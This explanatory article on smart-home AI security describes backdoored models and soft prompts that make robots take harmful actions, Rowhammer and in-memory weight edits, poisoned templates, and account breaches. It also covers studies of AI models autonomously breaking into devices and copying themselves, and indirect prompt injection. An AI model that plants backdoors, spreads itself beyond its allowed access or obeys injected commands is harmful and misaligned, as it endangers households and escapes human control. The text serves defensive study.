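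Attackers can also hide malware in a model's weights. Changing the last 8 bits of a 32-bit weight alters its value by at most about 0.003%, so a model with a million weights could hold a megabyte of hidden data and still work normally. The data is harmless until another program extracts and runs it. *MalModel* (2024) used a backdoor to control when this happened, and the attack succeeded on 24 of 58 Google Play apps that contained models.

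Language models also come with a template, an easily overlooked part that turns each conversation into the single stretch of text the model reads. In *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, Itach and Luz (2026) altered the template of a model running in Ollama so that it added their own instruction to every set of orders an AI agent sent. The agent could not see or override the addition, and the model's name and size stayed the same. They gained access through a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for setting up such agents. NVIDIA has since fixed the flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

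### Malicious models in public repositories

Attackers can sometimes deliver an altered file without breaking in, because people download models from strangers. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face with malicious code in their Pickle files. The code connected to a fixed internet address and gave whoever was at the other end control of the computer. The files were broken, but the malicious code was near the start, so it ran before the loading program reached the damaged part. Hugging Face's scanner did not flag the files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial than an active campaign.

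In September 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, another security company, showed how to impersonate a model's publisher. Programs often fetch a model by its publisher's name and its own name. If the publisher deletes its account, someone else can register the same publisher name and upload a different model under it. The researchers uploaded their own harmful code this way and reached systems on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A camera maker whose build computer fetched models by name could receive the wrong one without changing its own software. Requesting one exact version and checking its fingerprint would prevent this.

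Neither case involved a home device. In both, the malicious code would first have run on the computer that loaded the model. For a commercial camera, that computer would belong to the manufacturer, but a hobbyist could load the model directly on the home's hub.

### The robot that cut a model hand

A backdoored model can do more damage if it controls something that moves. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) lists the model supply chain as one of three routes for backdoors into robots that use language models. The others are poisoned training and misleading examples in the robot's instructions.

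Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, studied household robots at Binghamton University in New York State. They assumed a common arrangement in which a large language model runs on a central server and each robot has a small add-on called a soft prompt. This is a set of trained numbers, equivalent to 64 word fragments, that the system puts in front of every request to steer the model towards household tasks. The attacker cannot touch the server or the robot, but either trains the soft prompt or supplies the data for it. The attack has four steps:

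1. Use a search program to find invented words, such as "herical", that work well as triggers.
2. Add each trigger to a copy of 10% of the training requests, and pair those requests with a harmful plan.
3. Train the soft prompt on the clean and poisoned examples together.
4. Wait for the robot's owner to install it, then get a trigger into a request.

The researchers used 5,000 examples of household activities and planted two triggers in each of seven models. The harmful plan was to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand.

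| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success, first trigger | Attack success, second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 99.4% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 99.8% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-J-6B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| GPT2-Large | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

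Both measures are unusual. A plan that fetches the knife but goes no further counts as two-thirds of a successful attack. Clean accuracy here means only that an ordinary request produced no harmful step, so a useless but harmless plan would still score 100%.

The researchers therefore also ran plans for six ordinary tasks in a simulated home. With Llama-2-7B, 68.8% of the plans worked with a clean soft prompt and 70.7% with the backdoored one. The averages for the other four models in this test also rose slightly. Success rates on individual tasks changed much more. GPT2-Large's success at turning on a light fell from 51.5% to 25.0%, while its success at watching television rose from 0% to 27.3%. An owner would have trouble telling a backdoored planner from an unreliable one.

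Choosing the triggers with the search program also made the attack harder to discover. With ten triggers from the program, other words set off the harmful plan at most 2.5% of the time, compared with up to 71.6% with ten picked by hand or at random. The researchers could also assign a different plan to each trigger. In one version, the second trigger made the robot put a cat on the stove and turn on the stove, and both plans had a success rate of 99.1%.

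Finally, they put the planner on a real robot arm with a toy knife, toy fruit and a toy hand. When a request to serve an apple included the trigger, the robot placed the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the toy hand. Van Wonderen (2026), in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*, gives the trigger as "CF", while the revised paper gives it as "herical". The demonstration showed that a robot could carry out such a plan, but the success rates come from text requests. In a kitchen, somebody would have to say the trigger, and a speech recogniser might mishear an invented word.

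The researchers used small, open models and did not test defences in this study, though the Binghamton team has since built a plan checker called PROTEA. The attack route is realistic because, as researcher Adnan Siraj Rakin pointed out, many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may use one from a third party.

### Changing the model in memory

A device may check a model's file, load it, and then run a copy that somebody has altered in memory. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, demonstrated how an attack on the underlying computer could affect a model undetected by ordinary security tools (Garland, 2026, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*). Eclypsium's report calls the difference between the checked file and the running model an "integrity gap" (quoted in International Business Times, 2026, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model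 infrastructure*). In one example, the researchers altered the model's weights. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) identifies the host computer as the easiest target, because the model depends on its operating system and graphics drivers.

A program with enough rights can rewrite weights precisely. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, ran such an attack in the laboratory of Stealthium, a company that sells tools to detect it. A malicious Python module changed a model's weights in graphics memory using a method called rank-one model editing. In its simplest form, the edit is

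W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

W is one layer's table of weights, k is the list of numbers the model uses to represent a subject, and v is the output the attacker wants for that subject. When the input is k, the new layer gives exactly v. The output stays the same as before for any input that has nothing in common with k, meaning that its product with kᵀ is zero. The full method adjusts the formula to disturb other answers less. An attacker could change what an assistant tells a family about one brand of lock while leaving the rest of its knowledge largely intact.

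Rowhammer attacks need fewer access rights. A memory chip stores each bit as a charge that leaks away, so the chip refreshes it, typically every 64 milliseconds. A program that repeatedly opens the same rows of memory speeds up the leakage in neighbouring rows, and some of their bits flip before the next refresh. The program never writes to those rows, so the operating system's permissions do not stop the attack.

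The effect depends on which bit flips. A compressed weight has the value

(−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀) × scale

where each b is 0 or 1. The number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the last bit turns it into 4, which hardly matters. Flipping the first bit gives 10000101, or −128 + 5 = −123.

### Two attacks on ordinary memory

Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, used Rowhammer to plant a backdoor. Each memory chip has its own pattern of weak bits, and earlier attacks often flipped other bits along with the intended ones. The researchers planned the backdoor around everything that a particular chip would do:

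1. Hammer the memory in advance and record which bits flip reliably.
2. Score each bit of the model by how strongly a flip would push pictures with the trigger towards the attacker's answer.
3. Match blocks of weights to blocks of memory whose weak bits help the backdoor without reducing ordinary accuracy too far.
4. Free those blocks of memory at the right moment, so that the operating system puts the weights there.
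5. Hammer the neighbouring rows.

The tests used two image models that sort small photographs into ten classes. On three memory modules from different manufacturers, the attack success rate was close to 90%, and clean accuracy, which was 90 to 94% before the attack, stayed above 83%.

The trigger was a specially designed patch that often worked even without the bit flips. On one of the two models, it fooled the unaltered 8-bit version 62% of the time and the 32-bit version 49%. Bit flips on one memory module raised these rates to 95% and 90%. The flips also cut accuracy on clean inputs from 91% to about 85%, a drop that a maker monitoring its cameras might notice.

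*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, November 2026) described CoarseHammer, an attack that only ruins a model but needs much less information. Even a compressed network keeps a few numbers at high precision, often in 32 bits. Most are biases, constants that a layer adds to its results. Flipping bit number k changes a bias by its scale times 2ᵏ, and k can be as high as 31, compared with 7 for an ordinary compressed weight. In one image model, a random flip in these high-precision numbers typically cut accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a flip in the ordinary weights typically had no effect.

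The attacker has to know the model's structure, but not its weights or the data it learned from. Nearly any flip in the right region will do, which also makes the attack easier on memory with few weak bits. If each bit is weak with probability p, and the attacker has m blocks of memory to choose from, the chance of being able to hit at least one of n useful bits in a block of the model is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(m × n)

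If one in every hundred million bits is weak and there are 262,144 blocks of memory (one gigabyte), an attacker who needs one particular bit has a 0.26% chance of success. The chance rises to 93% if any of 1,000 bits will do.

Two of the ten models attacked resemble those in a smart home. The attack cut a spoken-keyword detector's accuracy from 92.0% to 9.0% and a person detector's from 85.4% to 50.2%, which is no better than chance. It took 24 to 32 seconds. In a separate simulation, the models kept learning while bits flipped, but both detectors still fell to chance accuracy in every run. A family would eventually notice that its camera had stopped recognising people, but a burglar may need the camera to fail for only one evening.

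### Attacks on graphics memory

The graphics cards that run larger models have the same weakness. GPUHammer, an earlier attack by University of Toronto researchers, cut a model's accuracy from 80% to under 1% by flipping one bit, according to Tom's Hardware. NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory, which stopped the attack.

In August 2026, the same university's GPUThor attack defeated that protection (The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). Error correction on these cards repairs one wrong bit in a small chunk of memory and detects two, but when three are wrong, it can produce a different wrong value without reporting an error. With the protection off, the researchers produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. With it on, a day of hammering one section of an RTX A6000's memory caused one silent error and 11 detected ones. Each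 detected error stopped everything running on the card until it was reset, so the owner would have had plenty of warning that something was wrong.

The researchers also used GPUThor to take full control of the host computer. An attacker with that much control can rewrite the model or its file directly and no longer has to flip bits.

### How exposed is a home hub?

| Attack | Hardware tested | What the attacker needs first |
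|---|---|---|
| ROBBIN | Desktop with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor and 8 GB DDR4 modules from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung | A program on the same computer and a copy of the model |
| CoarseHammer | Server with an Intel Kaby Lake processor and two 8 GB Samsung DDR4 modules | A program on the same computer and the model's structure |
| GPUThor | NVIDIA RTX A6000, A5000, A4500 and A4000 workstation cards | A program running on the graphics card |

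None of this was smart home equipment. A commercial speaker or camera normally runs only its maker's software, so the attacker would first have to break in. On cheap devices, breaking in often gives the attacker full rights immediately. Replacing the model's file would then be easier than flipping bits, and the change would survive a restart.

A hub that accepts add-ons from outside developers is more exposed, because ROBBIN and CoarseHammer assume an attacker who can run a program with few permissions, and an add-on can be that program. Hobbyists often run their hubs on small Intel computers, some with DDR4 memory, and may leave the same model loaded for months. Smaller devices are not necessarily safe, since Abumandour and colleagues cite earlier Rowhammer attacks on embedded systems and mobile devices. But the simplest devices may not be vulnerable, because a wake-word chip often keeps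 its model in static memory, which doesn't store bits as leaking charge. In most homes, an attacker is much more likely to get in through a malicious update or a stolen password than through Rowhammer.

### Checking the file

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash, and changing a single model weight changes the hash. A camera can calculate the hash of a downloaded model and compare it with the expected one. This check fails if the model and the expected hash come from the same update server, because an attacker who controls that server can replace both.

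Model signing solves that problem. The maker uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, and the camera checks the signature with a matching public key built in at the factory. An attacker who controls only the server cannot make a valid signature for a different file. If the secret key is also on the server, the attacker can use it to sign a different file, so makers should keep the key elsewhere.

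The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour, including adapters, settings, templates and loading code. Itach and Luz's altered template would pass a check that covered only the weights.

Secure boot checks signatures each time a device starts. Permanent code in the chip checks the first program before running it, that program checks the operating system, and so on. The maker has to extend this chain to the model. Otherwise, somebody could replace the detector in a second-hand camera and sell the camera with its other software intact.

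An old model can have a valid signature and a known flaw. Suppose version 12 of the person detector had a backdoor that the maker removed in version 13. An attacker who sent version 12 to an updated camera would pass the signature check. To prevent this, the camera keeps a counter that can only go up, and accepts a model only if

version ≥ counter

The drawback is that if version 14 turns out to be faulty, the maker can't simply go back to version 13 but must re-release it as version 15.

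### Checking the device and its memory

With attestation, the maker's server can ask a camera which model it has loaded:

1. The server sends a random number.
2. A protected part of the camera's chip combines it with the hashes it recorded at startup, and signs the result.
3. The server checks the signature, the random number and the hashes.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. A lock service could refuse requests from a camera that failed the test. However, the hashes usually describe the model as it was at startup, so they would not reveal a change made in memory an hour later, which is the gap Eclypsium describes.

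Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, as elsiejang1 explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Confidential computing uses protected hardware to keep the data in memory encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine, so other programs cannot read the weights or make precise edits to them. It has been available on some graphics processors since 2023. Encryption alone does not detect a flipped bit, though. The processor decrypts the damaged block into nonsense, which could still ruin the model, so the hardware also needs to check that the memory is unchanged.

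A device can instead recalculate the hash of the weights while the model runs. At 500 megabytes a second, a hub would need less than a millisecond to check the person detector that Abumandour and colleagues attacked, but more than six seconds to check a language model with 3.2 billion 8-bit weights. A hub could check the high-precision numbers more often than the rest, since they make up less than a tenth of the detector and are the ones that CoarseHammer attacks. It would still have to check the ordinary weights occasionally, because ROBBIN changes those.

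Two other defences did little against CoarseHammer. Limiting the size of the numbers inside the network made no difference to the attack's success rate. Aegis, which takes answers from randomly chosen points in the network, typically raised the number of flips the attacker needed from four to six.

Roy and colleagues suggest keeping models out of memory blocks that contain weak bits. This eliminated the effect of their bit flips, but the share of such blocks ranged from 7.1% on one module to 60.9% on another. A cheap hub probably has too little memory to lose more than half of it. Avoiding only the weakest blocks would leave more memory usable, but the researchers have not tested that against an attacker who adapts.

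Restarting the hub removes a change made to the model only in memory, because the device loads a clean copy from storage. The restart also destroys the evidence, and a malicious add-on that is still installed can repeat the attack.

### Scanning for backdoors

A file scanner searches for known kinds of malicious code and works best on formats such as Pickle. It cannot recognise a backdoor that consists only of unusual weights, so a maker has to test how the model behaves. For each possible answer, Neural Cleanse, a method for image models, looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that answer whatever else is in the picture. If one answer requires a much smaller pattern than the others, the model may have a backdoor.

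Attackers can design attacks to evade such scans. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that spreading a backdoor over many triggers weakens methods that look for a single strong signal. With ROBBIN, an auditor can also miss the altered weights by reloading the model from storage and scanning that clean copy while the hub keeps running the altered one.

### A valid signature on a backdoored model

Suppose the general image model that the camera maker downloaded already had a backdoor, and the backdoor survived the later training. The maker tests the finished detector on ordinary pictures, finds it accurate, and signs it. Every later check then succeeds. The hash matches, secure boot accepts the file, the version number is new, and attestation confirms that the camera is running exactly what the maker released. The detector still misses an intruder who carries the trigger.

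The signature shows only who released the file and that nobody has changed it since. The maker therefore has to test for backdoors before signing, and again after compression. It should also record the provenance of the original model and its adapters, as it would for training data.

### Models that hobbyists run at home

People who run their own models avoid sending recordings of their family to a company, but they have to do the checks that the maker would otherwise do. ekr (2026) considers local models somewhat safer than hosted ones, but notes that they may still behave maliciously if untrusted third parties trained them.

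A hobbyist may download a compressed version of a model made by a volunteer, with no signature from the original developer and no practical way to confirm that it matches the original. The hobbyist's home computer may use secure boot, but this normally covers the operating system and not a model downloaded later. No company keeps a list of approved model hashes for the computer or warns its owner about a bad version.

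With little effort, hobbyists can download models from the original developer's account, choose a format that cannot carry code, and record the file's hash so that they can detect later changes. They can also run the model under a separate user account that cannot change the hub's files. None of this would reveal a backdoor that was in the model from the start, so it is safer not to let a downloaded model unlock the door by itself.

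## Breaking into accounts, cloud services and local AI servers

An intruder who logs in as the family can watch the camera, talk to the assistant and open the door without poisoning or replacing a model.

A secure cloud service makes two kinds of check before it carries out a request. Authentication establishes who is asking, usually from a password. Authorisation establishes whether that person may do what they ask. If user u wants to carry out action a on device d, the service should agree only if

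u has logged in, and d belongs to a home that u is a member of, and u's role in that home permits a

Intruders usually get in where a system makes only some of these checks, or makes them badly.

| Way in | What the system checks | What it misses | What the intruder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused password | That the password is correct | Whether the owner typed it | Everything the owner can do in the app |
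| Stolen session | That the session is still valid | Whether it comes from the owner's phone or computer | The same, until the session ends |
| Cloud ownership fault | That the user has an account | Whether the device belongs to that user | Watch or control strangers' devices |
| Exposed administration page | A weak password, or nothing | Whether the request comes from inside the home | Read data and change settings |
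| Open AI server | Often nothing | Who is sending the request | Use, delete or replace the models |
| Leaked access token | That the token is genuine | Who is holding it | Whatever the token permits |
| Legitimate user | That the person has a login | Whether they still need it, and for what | Spy on the household or control its devices |

### Reused passwords and stolen sessions

People often use one password for several services, so attackers take email addresses and passwords leaked from one company and try them at another, which is called credential stuffing. If one pair in a thousand worked, a list of a million would open 1,000 accounts. In a brute-force attack, the attacker guesses the password or code. A program that made 100 guesses a second would try all 10,000 four-digit codes in under two minutes, but a limit of ten guesses an hour would make this take about six weeks.

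In May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Ring of failing to defend its customers against both. According to the FTC, Ring suffered several credential-stuffing attacks in 2017 and 2018. The company introduced multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code from the owner's phone, only in 2019, and did so badly. Intruders reached the stored videos, live video and account profiles of about 55,000 US customers. Some used the cameras' speakers to taunt children with racist slurs and threatened one family with physical harm unless it paid a ransom. These are the agency's allegations, and Ring settled the case. In April 2024, the FTC (2024) announced refunds of more than $5.6 million to customers.

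Multi-factor authentication protects the login but not the session that follows. After a successful login, the service gives the app or browser a session token, a long random string that saves the owner from logging in again for every request. Malware on a family laptop can copy this token, and an intruder can then use it to access the account as the parent who logged in. Changing the password shuts the intruder out only if the service also cancels existing sessions. Tying the session to a secret key in the laptop's chip gives stronger protection, because a copied token then does not work on another machine.

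### Cloud services that don't check who owns a device

Sammy Azdoufal built an app to drive his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller. The app gave him access to about 7,000 Romo vacuums, according to PetaPixel's *Someone Remotely Accessed the Cameras in 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums* (2026), which credits The Verge with the original report. DJI's servers accepted his own credentials for vacuums in 24 countries because of a configuration error, according to *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*.

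Vacuum Wars' *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Exposes Data* reports that the fault exposed live video, microphone audio and floor maps of people's homes. TechSpot adds that Azdoufal could see where the vacuums were, give them commands and reach other connected DJI devices.

The encryption between the vacuums and the servers was working properly, according to TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums*. Encryption stops outsiders from reading data on its way to the server, but here the server was giving the data to the wrong customer, so a strong password gave Romo owners no extra protection. DJI had only partly fixed the problem when the story came out, but it has since finished the fix and promised Azdoufal a $30,000 reward, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes*. Azdoufal could have reached 7,000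 vacuums, which does not mean that strangers watched 7,000 families.

At Wyze, another camera maker, the service did look up who owned each camera but got the wrong answer. Wyze told customers in February 2024 that about 13,000 of them had received still images from other people's cameras, and that 1,504 had tapped on one, which in some cases let them watch a video clip. The error happened without an attack, after an outage at Amazon's cloud service disconnected many cameras, which then all reconnected at once. Under the load, another company's caching program, which keeps copies of recently used data to save time, mixed up the records of devices and users. Wyze added a further check before customers could open a video.

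The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man describes January 2026 reports that an AI toy company's web portal let anyone with a basic login read tens of thousands of children's conversations with their toys.

Makers can easily test for missing ownership checks by creating two accounts and trying to open the first account's camera from the second. Customers can't safely or lawfully try this on other people's devices, so they have to rely on the maker. The Wyze fault would have been harder to find in advance because it appeared only under heavy load.

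### Administration pages and AI servers open to the internet

Many hubs, cameras and routers have a web page for changing their settings. Normally only someone on the home network can open it, but an owner who wants to check the camera from work may set the router to pass connections from the internet to that page. If the owner hasn't changed the default password, a stranger can read the camera's data, change its settings and perhaps go on to attack other devices in the house.

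Local AI servers have the same problem, and many have no password. By default, Ollama, a program for running language models at home, accepts requests only from the computer it runs on and does not ask for a login. A hobbyist who wants the smart home hub to use a model on a computer in the study has to let other machines connect. If the router also lets in connections from the internet, anyone who finds the address can use the model.

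Cisco's Talos security team reported in September 2025 finding more than 1,100 Ollama servers open to the internet, about a fifth of which were offering models that anybody could use. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 open servers in 130 countries. They had collected addresses over 293 days, so fewer would have been open on any one day. Businesses and researchers also use Ollama, so neither figure is a count of homes.

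An intruder with access to the Ollama server could run requests on the owner's electricity, delete the models or replace one with an altered model. The family's conversations may not be on the server, since the program that sends the requests usually stores them. The intruder can't open the lock directly through Ollama, because the model only generates commands and the hub carries them out. But if the hub runs them without checking, replacing the model would be enough to change what the hub does the next time somebody speaks to it.

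### Leaked access tokens

Programs use access tokens to act for a user without knowing the password. A token might let an energy display read the smart meter or a voice assistant control the lock. Hobbyists sometimes leak tokens in scripts they publish or in settings files they post on forums when asking for help. In Home Assistant, a popular hub program, a long-lived token has the same rights as the user who created it and works for ten years unless that user cancels it.

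The Isle of Man centre points out that AI devices may also store tokens for email, calendars and smart home controls. An intruder who breaks into one device, or into its maker's cloud, could use those tokens to get into services that had no weakness of their own. The family would see nothing odd in its login history, because using a stored token doesn't require a new login.

### People who already have access

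According to the complaint quoted in ABC30's *Ring security cameras gave every employee 'full access' to all customer video*, every Ring employee and every contractor at a firm in Ukraine could open and download any customer's videos, which Ring stored unencrypted. Before July 2017, Ring had no technical or procedural limits on this. One employee watched thousands of recordings of women in their bathrooms and bedrooms over several months, and stopped only after a colleague found out. Ring could not tell how many others had done something similar, because it had not monitored who opened which videos.

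The FTC alleged that Ring also had people review customers' private videos to train its algorithms, and that until January 2018 it neither told customers properly nor got their consent. The order required Ring to delete the videos and face data it had obtained before 2018 and anything it had developed from those videos. Ring also had to delete models and algorithms derived from videos that staff had reviewed unlawfully.

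Suppose one parent in the example household moves out after a separation. Their phone still has the app, so they can see when the other parent leaves for work, hear conversations through the speaker and turn off the heating. The platform treats all this as normal use. If the parent who left set up the system, they may be its only administrator, and the parent who stayed may be unable to remove them.

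### What AI adds to a break-in

Intruders who broke into Ring camera accounts could watch families and speak to them, but had to look through the recordings themselves. If a camera also writes descriptions of events, an intruder could spend a few minutes reading them instead of watching weeks of video. Transcripts of requests to the assistant may reveal an illness, a money problem or the date of a holiday.

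A learned routine can also show when a house is empty. The hub in the example household predicts that the family will be home at 18:00, and a burglar who could read that prediction would know how long the house would probably stay empty. The burglar could learn much the same by studying the lock's records for long enough, so AI mainly saves time here. The FTC's description of the Ring account break-ins includes spying, harassment and extortion, but no burglary planned in this way.

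When an assistant controls the whole home, an intruder no longer has to learn how each device works. One request could switch off the cameras, turn down the heating and unlock the back door, unless the lock requires a separate code.

An intruder with the family's login can also poison what the home's models learn, for example by adding a face to the camera's library. Changing the password does not undo this, so the family also has to check its stored faces, memories, automations and linked services.

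AI also helps people find weaknesses. Azdoufal used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to work out how the Romo communicated with DJI's servers. He reported what he found, but someone who wanted to spy on people could get the same help.

### Models that copy themselves between home devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic studied whether the intruder could itself be an AI model. They asked whether a small model could find weakly protected devices, set up copies of itself on them and continue without human help. They tested the parts of this process separately.

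| What they examined | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model | 15 real Android TV boxes | A model with 26 billion weights ran slowly |
| Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware | Nine types of hardware | A model with 9 billion weights succeeded on eight |
| Spreading from device to device | Eight simulated Android devices | GLM-5.2, a larger model, reached all eight in four of five trials |
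| Future small models | Forecast from past improvement | Small models match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 |

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the TV boxes cost about $55 each and that none had enough memory for the model, so the researchers put a piece of it on each one. The researchers installed the pieces themselves; the model did not break into the boxes. The model produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, a second, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes.

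The spreading test used cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. According to Wallstreetcn, GLM-5.2 found each device, got in and installed Llama 3.1, a smaller model with 8 billion weights, rather than a copy of itself. The smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence.

Small models did better at the installation step when earlier copies left notes about what had gone wrong. Their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, apparently because the small model could not formulate useful queries.

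Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' software started the AI programs, that the programs had orders to spread, and that the target devices required no login. A criminal could give the same orders. The lack of a login is the most important objection, because it means the test shows little about devices with decent protection. However, many cheap devices have very little protection. Wallstreetcn cites Kimwolf, a botnet of more than 2 million devices, mostly TV boxes of this kind and cheap routers.

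Two studies earlier in 2026 had gone further in some respects. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, freely available models broke into simple targets and copied themselves. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* tested a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another, on an isolated, deliberately vulnerable network of 33 machines that included devices of the kind found in homes. The worm ran its language model on machines with graphics processors and used them to direct its copies on weaker devices. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines in a week, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

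Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubt that self-replicating AI programs are an immediate threat, partly because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. This reason applies less to small models in homes, because a model with 8 billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up about 4 gigabytes, and few families monitor their network.

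As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported a small model completing the whole sequence, but the forecast runs until the end of the month. Even if it comes true, matching GLM-5.2 in a simplified test would not show that a small model could spread through real homes. Zhou and Freeman expect such a program to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. Ordinary malware such as Kimwolf can already take over millions of devices, so it is still the more likely threat to a family's TV box. An AI program's main advantage would be that it could adapt to devices its maker had never seen.

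Defences need not be perfect to stop a worm. Suppose each infected device infects R others before its owner disconnects or repairs it. After ten such rounds, 1,000 infected devices become

1,000 × R¹⁰

or about 6,200 if R is 1.2, but only about 107 if R is 0.8. A modest improvement in passwords and updates across many homes could make the difference.

### Passkeys and narrower permissions

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys:

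1. The owner's phone creates the pair, keeps the secret key and gives the service the public one.
2. At each login, the service sends a random number.
3. The phone asks for a fingerprint, face or code, then signs the number together with the address of the website.
4. The service checks the signature with the public key.

A passkey leaves no password to reuse or guess, so credential stuffing fails. A fake login page also fails, because its address doesn't match the real site's. Account recovery is often the weak point. If an intruder can still get in with an old password or a link sent to a hacked email account, the passkey adds little protection. It also doesn't stop an intruder from stealing a session after login, and it would not have protected the Romo owners.

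Giving each device its own credentials limits the damage from a stolen camera or vacuum, because those credentials should not work for anything else. But this protection depends on the server restricting each set of credentials to its own device. Although Azdoufal's credentials were unique to him, DJI's server accepted them for thousands of other vacuums.

Narrow tokens follow the principle of least privilege, giving each program or person only the permissions its task needs. An energy display, for example, should only be able to read the meter. A token that expires after an hour is of little use to somebody who finds it in an old forum post. The voice assistant is harder to limit because people buy it to control everything. A reasonable compromise is to let it switch lights and play music freely, but require confirmation on a phone each time before it opens a door or shows a camera feed.

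### Separate networks

The Isle of Man centre recommends putting smart devices on a separate Wi-Fi network, such as the guest network that many routers offer. A hijacked TV box then can't reach the family's laptops or a local AI server. It may still be able to attack a vacuum on the guest network, unless the router also keeps guest devices apart from each other. Some devices on a separate network stop responding to a phone on the main one, which tempts people to move them back.

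Separate networks do not help when somebody steals the password to the family's account, because the intruder's commands arrive through the maker's cloud, over the same connection as the family's own.

### Removing people who have left

After a resident moves out, deleting them from the app is only the start. The household also has to

- change the door codes and the Wi-Fi password,
- sign out old phones and cancel access tokens,
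- remove automations that the person created, and
- delete their face and voice from the recognition systems.

People who move into a house with smart devices already installed should reset them to factory settings, because a previous owner's account may still control them. Manufacturers could help by offering one command that removes a person's access everywhere, and by regularly reminding users who has access.

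Cutting off access quickly is usually good, but an abusive partner who suddenly loses it will know that somebody has discovered the monitoring, and may react violently. The person at risk may be safer planning the change with a domestic abuse service first, from a phone or computer that the partner can't monitor.

### Processing data at home

If the camera and hub analyse video and speech inside the house, the recordings do not have to go to the maker. If the recordings had stayed in the home, Ring's staff could not have downloaded them and DJI's server could not have sent them out. Local processing also keeps the family's routines out of a database that covers thousands of homes. Watching the camera from work weakens this protection, because the video then has to leave the house. End-to-end encryption, with keys only on the family's devices, can keep the maker from seeing the video on the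 way.

In return, somebody in the household has to install updates, protect the login, make backups and notice when something is wrong. They also have to encrypt the hub's storage, because otherwise a burglar who steals the hub can access its recordings. The thousands of open Ollama servers suggest that many people who run their own AI get at least one of these jobs wrong.

Local processing also gives insider access to whoever looks after the hub. That person may be able to read everyone else's requests and watch every camera, with no employer to set limits and no colleague to report them. Separate logins for each adult, and an access record that all of them can read but none can edit, would make such spying harder to hide.

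## Commands that reach the assistant without permission

An outsider can control a home without logging in by getting the family's own assistant to carry out the commands. The assistant reads or hears something the outsider produced, treats it as an instruction and calls a tool, which is a function the family has allowed it to use, such as opening a window. The cloud service's account checks don't stop this because a parent has logged in, the window belongs to their home and their role lets them open it.

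In indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides an instruction in material that the assistant handles for its user, such as an email. Voice assistants had an earlier version of this problem.

### Commands by loudspeaker, ultrasound and laser

Early voice assistants responded to any voice they picked up, including one from a loudspeaker. In June 2014, a Microsoft television advert showed an actor giving an Xbox a voice command, and viewers' consoles responded to it. In January 2017, a newsreader quoted a child who had ordered a doll's house through Alexa, and the broadcast set off orders on viewers' devices.

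A family can at least hear the television. *DolphinAttack* (2017) made the commands inaudible by using ultrasound. The attacker takes a recorded command m(t) and uses it to vary the strength of a tone with a frequency f above 20 kHz:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) × cos(2πft)

People can't hear this signal, but a real microphone distorts sound slightly and adds a little of the signal's square to its output:

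s² = ½ (1 + 2m + m²) × (1 + cos(4πft))

This expands to include m on its own, so the original command reappears at ordinary speech frequencies inside the microphone. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) reports that the method worked on assistants including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. Its range was under two metres. Later researchers extended this to 7.6 metres with an array of 61 loudspeakers, but windows and walls still weakened the signal.

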